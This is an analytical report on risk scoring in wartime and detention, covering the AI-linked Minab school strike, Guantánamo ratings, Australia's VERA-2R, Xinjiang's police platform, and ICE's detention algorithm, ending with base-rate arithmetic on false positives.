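American air strikes killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, on 2 February 2024, and in this case the military did answer directly when journalists asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in the targeting. A Central Command official named Moore said in an interview quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* that the command had been using computer vision "to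 identify where there might be threats". Moore was describing the command's general use of the software, which does not contradict the spokesperson's answer about this strike.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils.

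The origin of the mistake is fairly well documented. The building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base. The New York Times found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a painted sports field, new public entrances and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop American targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation.

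Staff should have caught this, because intelligence officers are expected to check the agency's data against recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the data is old. As of March, the investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information.

Accounts differ on the software's role. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March said investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also treats human error as the most likely cause. But it says that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision.

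In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based partly on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports its finding that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the cuts affected staff who worked on civilian harm and that the AI system was Palantir's. Both headlines present AI as the main cause, although it was one of several reported.

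The March and September accounts could both be true. The false information was an old label in a government database, which people had failed to update. Software that merges data feeds will display such a label alongside newer information, and it may look just as reliable. If officers assumed that the system had already checked the label, that would be automation bias (relying too much on the system), even though the system had not created the error. But nobody has published evidence of what the officers saw or believed, so they may simply have failed to check under pressure.

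The same error has happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The Minab strike alone therefore cannot show that Maven makes such mistakes more common.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent them. Such features seem feasible. For instance, a program could compare the date of a target's file with recent satellite images and warn an officer that a sports field had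 appeared since. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who also thinks AI could help militaries improve their record.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September report, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Iran accused the United States in November of using both Maven and Claude in its military operations. The claim that both were in use is much better supported than any claim that either caused the deaths at Minab.

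The Pentagon has not publicly explained the cause. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, and had not officially admitted harming civilians. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg learned that senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Five days later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out "when the time comes", according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026, *Хегсет*). The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

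## How is dangerousness scored in wartime and security detention?

Officials cannot undo a mistaken strike, but they can review a detention and release the person. To decide, they have to estimate what the person would do if free. People produce most of the known ratings of this kind. At Guantánamo Bay, military analysts read intelligence files and gave detainees a risk level. In Australia, psychologists score a checklist before a court decides whether a convicted terrorist should stay in prison after the sentence ends. The clearest case of software picking people for detention is in Xinjiang, in north-western China, where a police system flagged more than 24,000 people in one week.

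### Risk levels at Guantánamo

The US military brought the first prisoners to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002. Until 2009, analysts in the task force responsible for them wrote classified assessments of the people held there, and WikiLeaks published 765 of these in April 2011. Almost all explain why the government was holding the man. Most also grade the risk he posed and his value as a source of intelligence, each on a four-level scale, and recommend releasing or keeping him. Government documents named various acts and affiliations as risk factors, but analysts chose the level by judgement rather than by formula.

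For *The Predicates of Military Detention at Guantánamo*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2016) and his assistants extracted the acts and affiliations that each file attributed to the detainee. Huq tested statistically which of these were associated with a higher risk rating, then matched the files to New York Times data on how long each man had been held. The average was 2,180 days, or about six years, but some men left after a few hundred days and others had been held for more than 5,000.

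Explicit threats made in custody at Guantánamo were the best predictor of a higher risk rating. Taking part in hostilities and having links with a radical mosque did not predict a higher rating, although the government's own documents treated both as risk factors. Affiliation with the Taliban or al-Qaeda was the best predictor of how long a man was detained. Having fought, attended a training camp or stayed at a terrorist guesthouse was also associated with longer detention, but making threats made little or no difference to its length.

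The analysts may still have considered fighting dangerous. Everyone in the files had been captured and sent to Cuba, many on suspicion of fighting, so the allegation may have done little to distinguish them. The task force could also witness threats itself, whereas its information about Afghanistan was often second-hand. But a threat can be a reaction to imprisonment, which would make it a poor guide to what the man would do at home.

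The ratings evidently did not determine who was transferred. When the files came out, The New York Times reported that about a third of the 600 men already transferred to other countries had been rated high risk. Huq also considers whether the assessments were written to justify transfer decisions, in which case they would be poor evidence of the real reasons for holding anyone.

One of his results is relevant to membership scores like the one in the invented town. Some American courts have inferred that a detainee belonged to al-Qaeda or the Taliban from acts such as attending a training camp. In the files, al-Qaeda membership was closely correlated with training camps and guesthouses, but Taliban membership was not positively correlated with any recorded behaviour. These features could therefore have helped to identify members of al-Qaeda but not of the Taliban. Even the al-Qaeda result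 may be partly circular, since an analyst may have recorded a man as a member because he had reportedly been at a camp.

Huq studied what went into the ratings, not whether they were accurate. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with what the men did after release. Software trained to imitate the analysts would have learned to give weight to threats made in custody, whether or not those threats predicted later behavior.

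Periodic Review Boards, which President Obama ordered in 2011, decide whether a detainee must stay at Guantánamo because he remains a "continuing significant threat" to American security. Officials from six departments and agencies sit on the boards. Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, describes such reviews in *The viability of data-reliant predictive systems in armed conflict detention* (2019). The boards consider the detainee's past conduct, his present attitudes and circumstances, and whom he might associate with later. The United States conducts these reviews as a matter of policy and does not accept that the law of war requires them.

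### The argument over a wartime algorithm

Bridgeman was responding to Deeks's suggestion that the military might build its own version of a bail score. Both wrote for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2019, after a workshop at Harvard Law School. Their views overlapped, and Deeks herself warned of what computer scientists call the "portability trap", in which a tool built for one setting misleads people in another. Bail and parole scores draw on facts that officials can confirm, such as age and past convictions, in a society those officials know well, but an army abroad may not know which facts matter.

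Bridgeman went further and asked whether anyone could build a usable model during a war. Alliances shift and the signs of a threat change, so a feature that identified fighters last year may identify the wrong people now. The army also has to collect its data from communities on the other side, who have good reason to withhold it. And before it can build the model, it must have captured a number of people and found out which of them were dangerous.

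She also says that such models generally need millions of data points or more, which is too demanding as a general rule. A points table with three features, like the one in the invented town, needs only a few hundred files, and a review board may want only a simple tool. Collecting more files would not fix the weakness she identifies in the outcomes.

Suppose an army holds 1,000 people, releases the 600 who seem safest, and later learns that 30 of them rejoined the fight. It has no outcomes for the 400 who worried it most, so a score built from these records would be guesswork for the people whose cases are hardest. The count of 30 is also uncertain, because it leaves out men who returned to the fight unnoticed and may include men recaptured because of a false tip. Guantánamo is a partial exception to the lack of outcomes, because the US government transferred many men it had rated high risk,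 but a few hundred men from one conflict would be a weak basis for a score in the next.

Officers had told Deeks that the military's records were scattered over many systems. To address the shortage of data, she urged the military to start preserving its records in a usable form, to draw on records from criminal cases against former detainees, and perhaps to share data with allies. These steps would help fill other gaps, but they would not supply outcomes for people who were never released.

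Deeks spent longer on an objection of principle, raised by a judge, that it is unfair to hold someone because of what other people with the same characteristics had done. The law of war also requires detention to rest on the individual's own activities. Deeks offered three replies. First, if testing showed that the algorithm predicted better than people, its statistical basis might be worth accepting, especially since it would sometimes recommend release. Second, officials would still make the decision and could consider things like remorse. Third, judges who believe they look only at the person in front of them are probably drawing on earlier defendants who seemed similar.

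The third reply is persuasive about judges, but it does not help an army that has never tested its algorithm, and the first depends entirely on such a test. Bridgeman ended with the same comparison, asking whether the software would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than the existing, flawed way of deciding. Huq's results suggest that those flaws may be considerable, so Bridgeman's standard may be easier to meet than it first appears. To find out, the military would have to measure how often its own boards are wrong.

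### Australia's checklist

An Australian court can make a continuing detention order to keep a convicted terrorist in prison after the sentence has ended. It must first find it highly probable that the offender's release would create an unacceptable risk of a serious terrorism offence. It must also find that no less restrictive measure would be enough, such as an extended supervision order, which lets the person live in the community under conditions. The court must consider the report of an expert, usually a clinical psychologist. The government gives these experts a tool called VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, Version 2 Revised).

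VERA-2R is a checklist and involves no algorithm. A trained assessor works through up to 45 risk factors, such as perceived grievances, and then judges the person's overall risk to be low, moderate or high. Psychologists call this structured professional judgement, because the list guides the assessor, who decides the rating without adding up points.

In 2018 the Department of Home Affairs commissioned Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University to review VERA-2R and a second tool, Radar, which is meant to detect radicalisation. In *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, they found that the manuals relied largely on theory, second-hand citations and media articles. They also counted more than 1,500 variables that research had linked to radicalisation or violent extremism, of which VERA-2R covered 14 per cent. No usable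 form could cover them all, so the low coverage is less troubling than two other findings. The research agreed on only three themes: being male, being young and the importance of social networks. VERA-2R's social factors, however, had more to do with beliefs and behaviour than with the people an offender actually knew.

For an experiment, the researchers then wrote one- to four-page descriptions of real people and removed any mention of violent or terrorist acts. Some of the people had been violent extremists, while others were non-violent extremists, gang members or ordinary controls. Thirty assessors each rated about four cases with one of the two tools. Ten were novices, nine were experts and eleven had been trained in terrorism risk assessment.

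| Result for VERA-2R | Figure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent extremists rated high risk | 60% | The other 40% were missed |
| Others rated low risk | 64% | The other 36% were rated too high |
| Chance that a violent extremist was ranked above someone else | 60% | 50% is a coin toss, 100% is perfect |
| Agreement between assessors on the risk factors | 0.24 | 0 is chance, 1 is perfect |

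An Australian news site, The New Daily (2023), reported that the tools were no better at prediction than flipping a coin. For VERA-2R, the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Its ranking figure of 60 per cent had a margin of error from 46 to 75 per cent, which is consistent with either chance or a moderately useful tool. Radar was good at identifying radicalised people, although Corner and Taylor suspected that its assessors had relied on their own knowledge instead of the tool.

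The study's task was harder than a court assessment in some ways and easier in others. Real experts may interview the offender and spend far longer than an hour on a case. But trained assessors said that real files often held even less information than the study's descriptions. The mix of cases also made the task easier, because the assessors did best with the ordinary controls, whom they correctly rated low risk, and tended to rate violent extremists as only moderate risk. In court, everyone under assessment is a convicted terrorist, so there are no controls to raise the assessors' accuracy.

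A later study had similar results on prediction but not on agreement between assessors. In *Testing the reliability and validity of the VERA-2R*, Cherney and Belton (2024) scored 50 people who had radicalised in Australia. *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024), a shorter paper on this work, reports that the assessors agreed well but the tool's predictive validity was low. The two assessors were the researchers themselves, who could easily have settled on a shared reading of the factors, whereas Corner and Taylor's thirty assessors came from different backgrounds. Agreement between assessors also doesn't show that their scores are accurate.

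Corner and Taylor proposed improvements and did not recommend scrapping either tool. They noted that a weak predictor can still help staff plan how to manage an offender. A continuing detention order, however, depends on the prediction.

### The report the court did not see

The department received the review in May 2020. That December, the Victorian Supreme Court considered whether to keep Abdul Nacer Benbrika, who had led a terrorist organisation and had just finished a 15-year sentence, in prison. His expert witness argued that VERA-2R was not an appropriate way to predict offending. As Justinian recounts in *Brandis era terror laws ripe for parody*, Justice Andrew Tinney dismissed this evidence as showing a lack of regard for the tool "bordering on contempt". Neither the judge nor Benbrika knew that the government had a report making much the same criticism. The court ordered three more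 years of detention.

The review came to light because Grant Donaldson, the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, noticed it on Corner's web page and used his legal powers to obtain it. Naylor (2024), in *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*, describes what followed. In December 2022, a month after the review became public, Benbrika asked the court to reconsider his detention. A different judge, Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth, wrote that what happened in the case "should never have happened". She found that the government had breached its duty to disclose evidence in the offender's favour, and that someone had asked the researchers to rewrite the report in a way that suited the department better.

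In December 2023 Hollingworth replaced Benbrika's detention order with a supervision order. She set it for one year instead of the three the government wanted, partly so that the government would not benefit from withholding the report. The government's expert put his risk at "moderate-low" and his own expert called it minuscule, but Hollingworth still found an unacceptable risk that he would radicalise others. Discrediting the tool had weakened one piece of evidence, but the court still had to predict what he might do.

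In March 2023 Donaldson recommended abolishing continuing detention orders, arguing that there were too few terrorist offenders for meaningful statistics and that courts were making "untestable" predictions. An offender who stays in prison has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. He also noted that Britain and New Zealand had no comparable scheme. The Strategist's *Protecting Australians from convicted terrorists* called his recommendation a misjudgement and favoured gradual reform, arguing that the orders are part of a wider system for managing offenders after their sentences. The department supported continuing to use both tools.

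The government took more than three years to respond formally. In August 2026 it introduced a bill to extend key counter-terrorism powers for another three years (Rowland and Burke, 2026, *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws*). These included post-sentence orders, which would otherwise expire on 7 December 2026, as the opposition politician Julian Leeser noted in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026; Second Reading* (2026). The bill would also make control orders, an existing set of restrictions, the main way to manage serious terrorist offenders in the community. In November, *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of "Fascist-Ready" Counterterrorism Laws* (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, 2026) reported that a counter-terrorism bill had passed. It was probably this one, given the deadline.

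### Xinjiang's automated flags

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform is software that selects people for investigation. Police in Xinjiang have used it in a campaign against Uyghurs and other Muslims, which the government describes as counter-terrorism. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials used to enter information and receive the platform's alerts. The app directed them to people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their front door or had particular software on their phones.

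Many of the rules were simple conditions. For instance, anyone driving a car registered to another person was to be investigated. Such rules are an algorithm, but a much cruder one than the model thought to be behind Lavender. The system Human Rights Watch described worked more like a set of alarms than a graded estimate of danger.

According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Together, these groups made up about two-thirds of those flagged. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in 2019 as part of the China Cables, documents that the Chinese embassy in London called fabricated.

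These counts can't be used to work out the platform's precision, because a detention does not show that the person was dangerous. They do show that few safeguards kept flagged people out of the camps. Under another bulletin in the same leak, officials had to send people for training if they could not rule out suspicion, so a person had to be cleared to stay free. Human Rights Watch later examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the platform had flagged most of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

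### What armies use now

Israel's rule over the West Bank offers the closest known military parallel. In 2021 The Washington Post, drawing on soldiers' accounts, described an army database called Wolf Pack that held profiles of nearly every Palestinian there, each with a security rating. When a soldier photographed someone with a linked phone app, the screen changed colour to show whether to detain them, arrest them or let them go. The app recognised the face and retrieved the instruction, but it is unclear whether software or an intelligence officer had assigned the underlying rating.

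According to an August 2025 investigation by the Guardian and +972 Magazine, an Israeli system known as "noisy message" scans texts between Palestinians in the West Bank and gives each text a risk rating based on whether it contains suspicious words. A text about weapons or wanting to die could raise an alert. An intelligence source quoted in the same investigation said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in a separate store of recorded phone calls. A more accurate score would not protect someone the army had already decided to arrest if the data were used only to justify that decision.

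The best-documented American detention score is a civilian one, used by the immigration service. Deeks thought in 2019 that armed forces might already be using detention algorithms in classified settings. If any do, they have not published what the software predicts, which cases it was trained on or how often the people it rated dangerous turned out to be dangerous.

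## What happened when US immigration officers were given a detention score?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport and can hold them while immigration courts decide their cases. The lawful purpose of this civil detention is to stop people fleeing or harming others, not to punish them. Since 2012 ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to hold. The software has no military role, but lawsuits and records requests have revealed its scoring rules, its recommendations and the officers' final decisions. Outsiders have never obtained all three for a wartime system.

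*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) gives the fullest account of the rules. When Evans and Koulish first asked how the algorithm worked, the government replied that it had no relevant records. They sued, and under a settlement they received more than 1,700 pages of documents and the outcomes of 1.4 million assessments. They also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors but received none.

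The Obama administration introduced the software as a reform, hoping that officers would detain only people who posed a real risk. ICE tried it in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. At that point it guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year.

### Two scores and a supervisor

An officer begins by asking about vulnerabilities such as serious illness or pregnancy. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain convictions, and calculates two scores. The danger score comes mostly from criminal records and depends on how serious and recent the offences are. The flight score estimates whether the person will abscond. It comes mostly from an interview, and ties such as a family or a settled address reduce it. The software uses thresholds to rate each score as low, medium or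 high.

The two ratings together determine the recommendation. The software could originally recommend release, detention without bond, or detention with the option of paying a bond of at least $1,500 to get out. In middling cases it made no recommendation, and a supervisor decided.

A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and must type a justification to override a recommendation, but not when the software leaves the choice open. Supervisors may look at the individual factors behind a rating but don't have to. Some detainees can later ask an immigration judge to release them, but the judge does not see the software's result.

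In the first weeks of national use, the software recommended release for 0.8 per cent of people and left the decision to supervisors for 20 per cent. ICE released 10 per cent without bond, but it also detained 76 per cent without bond, although the software had recommended this for 47 per cent.

Some of the points are hard to explain as estimates of danger. A drink-driving charge that had brought someone to ICE's attention added 7 points even without a conviction, as many as kidnapping or intentional homicide. When the software chose how secure a detention centre the person needed, it counted the same charge as a minor or moderate offence. Evans and Koulish take the difference as a sign that the extra points reflected a political preference for detention. It could also be that drunk drivers are dangerous on the road but not in detention.

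### One man under four sets of rules

Suppose a man entered the United States without permission in 2005. Police charge him with driving without a licence, and he comes to ICE's attention. He has one earlier traffic conviction, from two years ago. He has a valid passport and has lived for years at the same address with his daughter, who is a US citizen.

Under the original rules, the new charge and the old conviction each add 2 points, so his danger score is 4, the highest that still counts as low. He loses one point for living with family, one for the settled address, two for a citizen child and one for the passport, so his flight score is −5, also the highest that counts as low. The software recommends release. Without the passport he would score −4, a medium risk, and the software would leave the decision to a supervisor.

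| Rules in force | Danger | Flight | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to January 2014 | 4, low (limit 4) | −5, low (limit −5) | Release |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 4, medium (limit for low now 3) | −10, low (limit −2) | None: supervisor decides |
| From February 2015 | 0, low | Low (limit 1) | Release |
| From June 2017 | Low, if the scoring was unchanged | Low, if the scoring was unchanged | Detain, or supervisor decides |

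In January 2014 the man's danger rating rises from low to medium because ICE lowered the threshold, although he has done nothing new. A year later it returns to low because ICE stopped counting minor traffic offences.

The 2015 rules also changed what the flight score measured. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, so if the man had arrived that spring, he would have been rated a high flight risk despite his daughter and his settled address. A record of absconding no longer counted. The administration had made recent arrivals a priority for deportation, and ICE rewrote the score to match. The released records contain no test of whether the date of entry predicted absconding, though recent arrivals may well have fewer reasons to stay and attend court.

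### Officers' objections and the rewriting of the score

ICE told its field offices that the January 2014 changes would bring the software closer to the decisions they were already making. The agency expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations. In February 2013 supervisors had overridden a quarter of the software's recommendations. The most common reason was that the software recommended bond for people in a fast-track deportation process, whom supervisors detained without bond. The second most common reason was drink-driving. In about 30 per cent of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the software recommended. Some offices detained all these drivers automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

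Although the revision was harsher in other ways, it made release easier for people with strong family ties and no criminal record, and reduced the points for petty theft. Evans and Koulish found that ICE made the changes because supervisors disagreed with the ratings. They found no sign that it was responding to crimes later committed by people rated low risk.

Overrides can reveal faults in a score. ICE acknowledged that its software did not account for some relevant facts, including threats to national security and conditions in a person's home country. But ICE would have had to follow people after release to find out whether the supervisors' decisions were better than the software's recommendations. If ICE judges a score only by how rarely staff override it, a score that copies their existing decisions will rate best.

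In *The Human Factor* (2019), Robert Koulish and the political scientist Ernesto Calvo used the 1.4 million cases to measure "dissent", meaning a recorded disagreement with the software. Staff had to enter a reason each time they disagreed. ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, so Koulish and Calvo concentrated on two that each stayed in force for many months. Changes in dissent within either period could not have come from a change in the algorithm's rules.

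| | Version used after the 2012 election | Version used from May 2015 to October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent in low-danger cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent in high-danger cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part of the gap that the model left unexplained | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Staff objected less often under the later version, and objections fell much more steeply in high-danger cases than in low-danger ones. By 2016 staff almost never disputed a high rating, but they still objected in a fifth of low-danger cases.

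To interpret the gap, Koulish and Calvo used a method that economists often apply to pay differences between groups. It estimates how much of a gap comes from measured differences between the cases, such as flight risk or how busy the office was, and how much remains. They call the remainder "punitive bias", which is too strong a term because the remainder also includes the effects of everything the model left out. For example, an officer might object to a low rating because the file mentions a threat that the software cannot count. The listed variables also omit mandatory detention, which is more likely to apply to people with serious records. Officers have little reason to dispute a recommendation to detain someone when the law requires detention.

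The evidence on workload is weak. Koulish and Calvo expected busy officers to object less, because writing a reason takes time. In the earlier version, a larger total caseload did go with a smaller unexplained gap, but in the later one it went with a larger one. The unexplained gap also grew with the number of low-danger cases an office handled and shrank with the number of high-flight-risk cases. But these two numbers had a correlation of at least 0.98, so the model cannot reliably separate their effects.

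Politics probably mattered more. ICE officers had sued the Obama administration over its enforcement policy in 2012. As the 2016 election approached, their dissent rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent, although the rules had not changed. Offices were also getting busier, so the election's own effect is hard to isolate. One week in September provides stronger evidence. On Monday the 26th, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Dissent in low-danger cases, which averaged 26 per cent over the surrounding six weeks, reached 43.5 per cent on Tuesday and 53.1 per cent on Wednesday. The people being assessed are unlikely to have changed that much in two days. The 26 per cent baseline is uncertain, though, because another table in the paper gives 7.4 per cent for what seem to be the same cases.

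The published version of *The Human Factor* adds in its abstract that larger gaps in dissent led to more punitive scoring rules. ICE's explanation of the 2014 revision supports this, but the period had only two major revisions, too few to establish a general pattern.

### The end of the release recommendation

Soon after Trump took office in January 2017, the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, told officers to stop treating some immigration violations as more important than others. Many more people with little or no criminal record entered detention as a result. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) report that in ICE's New York office, overrides of the software's recommendations in cases rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15 per cent in February to almost 40 per cent in May. In June ICE released a new version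 of the software that never recommended release, and overrides quickly fell.

ICE confirmed the change. In Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke said that the software could still make recommendations on bond and that deportation officers always made the final decision. But in the New York records, the software had not recommended bond for anyone since February 2015.

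Those records came from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which had to sue ICE to get them. David Hausman, a doctoral student who had worked as an immigrants' rights lawyer, analysed them for a court case in *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020). In 1,196 of the 20,433 decisions, the software rated the person low on both danger and flight risk. Up to 5 June 2017, ICE released or offered bond to 409 of 874 such people, or 47 per cent. From then until September 2019, it did so for 12 of 322, or under 4 per cent.

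These two averages hide an earlier fall. The table gives the figures for each year, with 2017 split in two by subtracting the other years from Hausman's before-and-after totals.

| New York decisions | People rated low on both | Software recommended release | ICE granted release or bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 (56%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 (65%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 (24%) |
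| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 32 (21%) |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 4 (4%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 3 (4%) |

In 2013 ICE's New York office was more lenient than the software. It freed or offered bond to at least 29 people whom the software had not recommended for release. By 2015 the office was much harsher. The software recommended release for 79 people that year, and ICE kept at least 49 of them in detention without bond.

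### The Velesaca case

In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE on behalf of people detained by its New York office. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, they objected that ICE had almost entirely stopped releasing people and had altered the software. The law lets ICE hold or release these people, and the lawyers argued that it therefore had to consider each person individually. They said detainees waited weeks or months for a proper hearing before an immigration judge, and that about 40 per cent of those who got one won release on bond.

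The government denied that a "no-release policy" existed. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein quotes a sworn statement by William Joyce, deputy director of the New York office, who said that officers reviewed every case individually and that most people did badly in these reviews for good reason. Of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 financial year, 2,108 had a conviction or a pending criminal charge. Joyce also said that people whom ICE released were increasingly missing their hearings.

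Joyce's figures help explain why the office detained most of the people it arrested, but not why it detained nearly all of those whom ICE's own software rated low on both danger and flight risk, because those ratings already took criminal records into account. ICE could have argued that the ratings were unreliable, and it might have been right, since their accuracy had not been tested, but Joyce did not make that argument in the statement.

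Individual review would not have freed everyone. Jose Velesaca, one of the two men who brought the case, had two convictions for drink-driving, and an immigration judge refused him bond because of them after a full hearing.

Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020, an interim order for which the detainees had to show that they were likely to win. He noted in his opinion that courts have inferred a general policy from an agency's conduct even when the agency denied having one. In one earlier case, two ICE offices had refused every request for release over eight months.

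The parties settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to make individual decisions. But in March 2025 the detainees' lawyers returned to court, accusing ICE of breaking the agreement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's (2025) summary of a Law360 report, the lawyers said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. They put the detention rate at 99.8 per cent, which implies about 500 decisions. This is the lawyers' claim, and unlike the earlier figures, it is not limited to people rated low risk. If it is correct, Trump's return to office cannot be the main explanation, because Joe Biden was president for all but the last few weeks of the period.

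### How much did the software do?

Releases could have fallen after the 2017 change because officers followed the new recommendations, or because managers were demanding more detention anyway. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares ICE's decisions before and after 5 June 2017 to try to isolate the effect of the change. People who came before officers within a short period should be much alike, so a sudden drop in releases on that date would suggest that something changed that day. A policy that had been tightening for months would produce a gradual decline.

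The share of decisions that granted release or bond suddenly fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. The software had begun to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten, partly because it now left two-thirds fewer cases for supervisors to decide. Officers disagreed with its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. When they ordered a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

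This is good evidence that the new version changed decisions, but it does not separate the software's influence from management's. ICE's managers ordered the new version, so the drop was an effect of their policy, which the software helped carry out. If they also told supervisors that week to stop releasing people, the drop includes the effect of that instruction. Supervisors became more willing to overrule a release, which would fit such an instruction, though they may simply have been deferring to the software. The new version also changed the flight scores, and Hausman could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing the release recommendation.

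The New York figures suggest that management played a large role. Among people rated low on both danger and flight risk, the share whom ICE freed or offered bond halved from 42 per cent in 2016 to 21 per cent in early 2017, while the software was still recommending release for almost all of them. It fell to 4 per cent after the software stopped recommending release. In 2018 the software made no recommendation, either to release or to detain, for 144 of the 163 people in this group, and supervisors detained at least 139 of those 144. Removing the release recommendation may still have made detention easier, since supervisors no longer had to write down a reason for detaining a low-risk person.

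Hausman found that, before the change, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman had not seen this pattern in any study of judges setting bail. Automation bias is also a poor explanation for it, because officers who simply trusted the software would have followed both kinds of recommendation. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers did this because they think it worse to release a dangerous person by mistake than to detain a harmless one.

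The software therefore had much more influence when it recommended detention than when it recommended release. In the last five months in which it could recommend release, it did so for 148 low-risk people in New York, but at least 116 of them stayed in detention without bond.

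## How many people does an accurate score flag wrongly?

There is no public figure for the accuracy of ICE's score, and such a figure would not by itself reveal how many people the software flagged wrongly. That number depends on the base rate and on two properties of the score. The detection rate is the share of people with the trait whom the software flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. Together they determine precision:

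correct flags = base rate × detection rate

wrong flags = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + wrong flags)

In a hypothetical region of one million adults, 20,000 (2 per cent) are fighters. The table shows one score at two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 16,000 (80%) | 18,000 (90%) |
| Fighters missed | 4,000 | 2,000 |
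| Civilians flagged | 9,800 (1%) | 98,000 (10%) |
| Precision | 62% | 16% |

At the strict threshold, the false positive rate is 1 per cent, which means that 1 per cent of civilians are wrongly flagged. But 38 per cent of the people flagged are civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1 and even a small fraction of them is a large share of everyone flagged.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) expresses the same arithmetic through the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. At the strict threshold the ratio is 80, so the software is 80 times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian. To reach a precision of 90 per cent with a base rate of 2 per cent, it would need a ratio of 441. At that ratio, if it still detected 80 per cent of the fighters, it could flag only about one civilian in 550.

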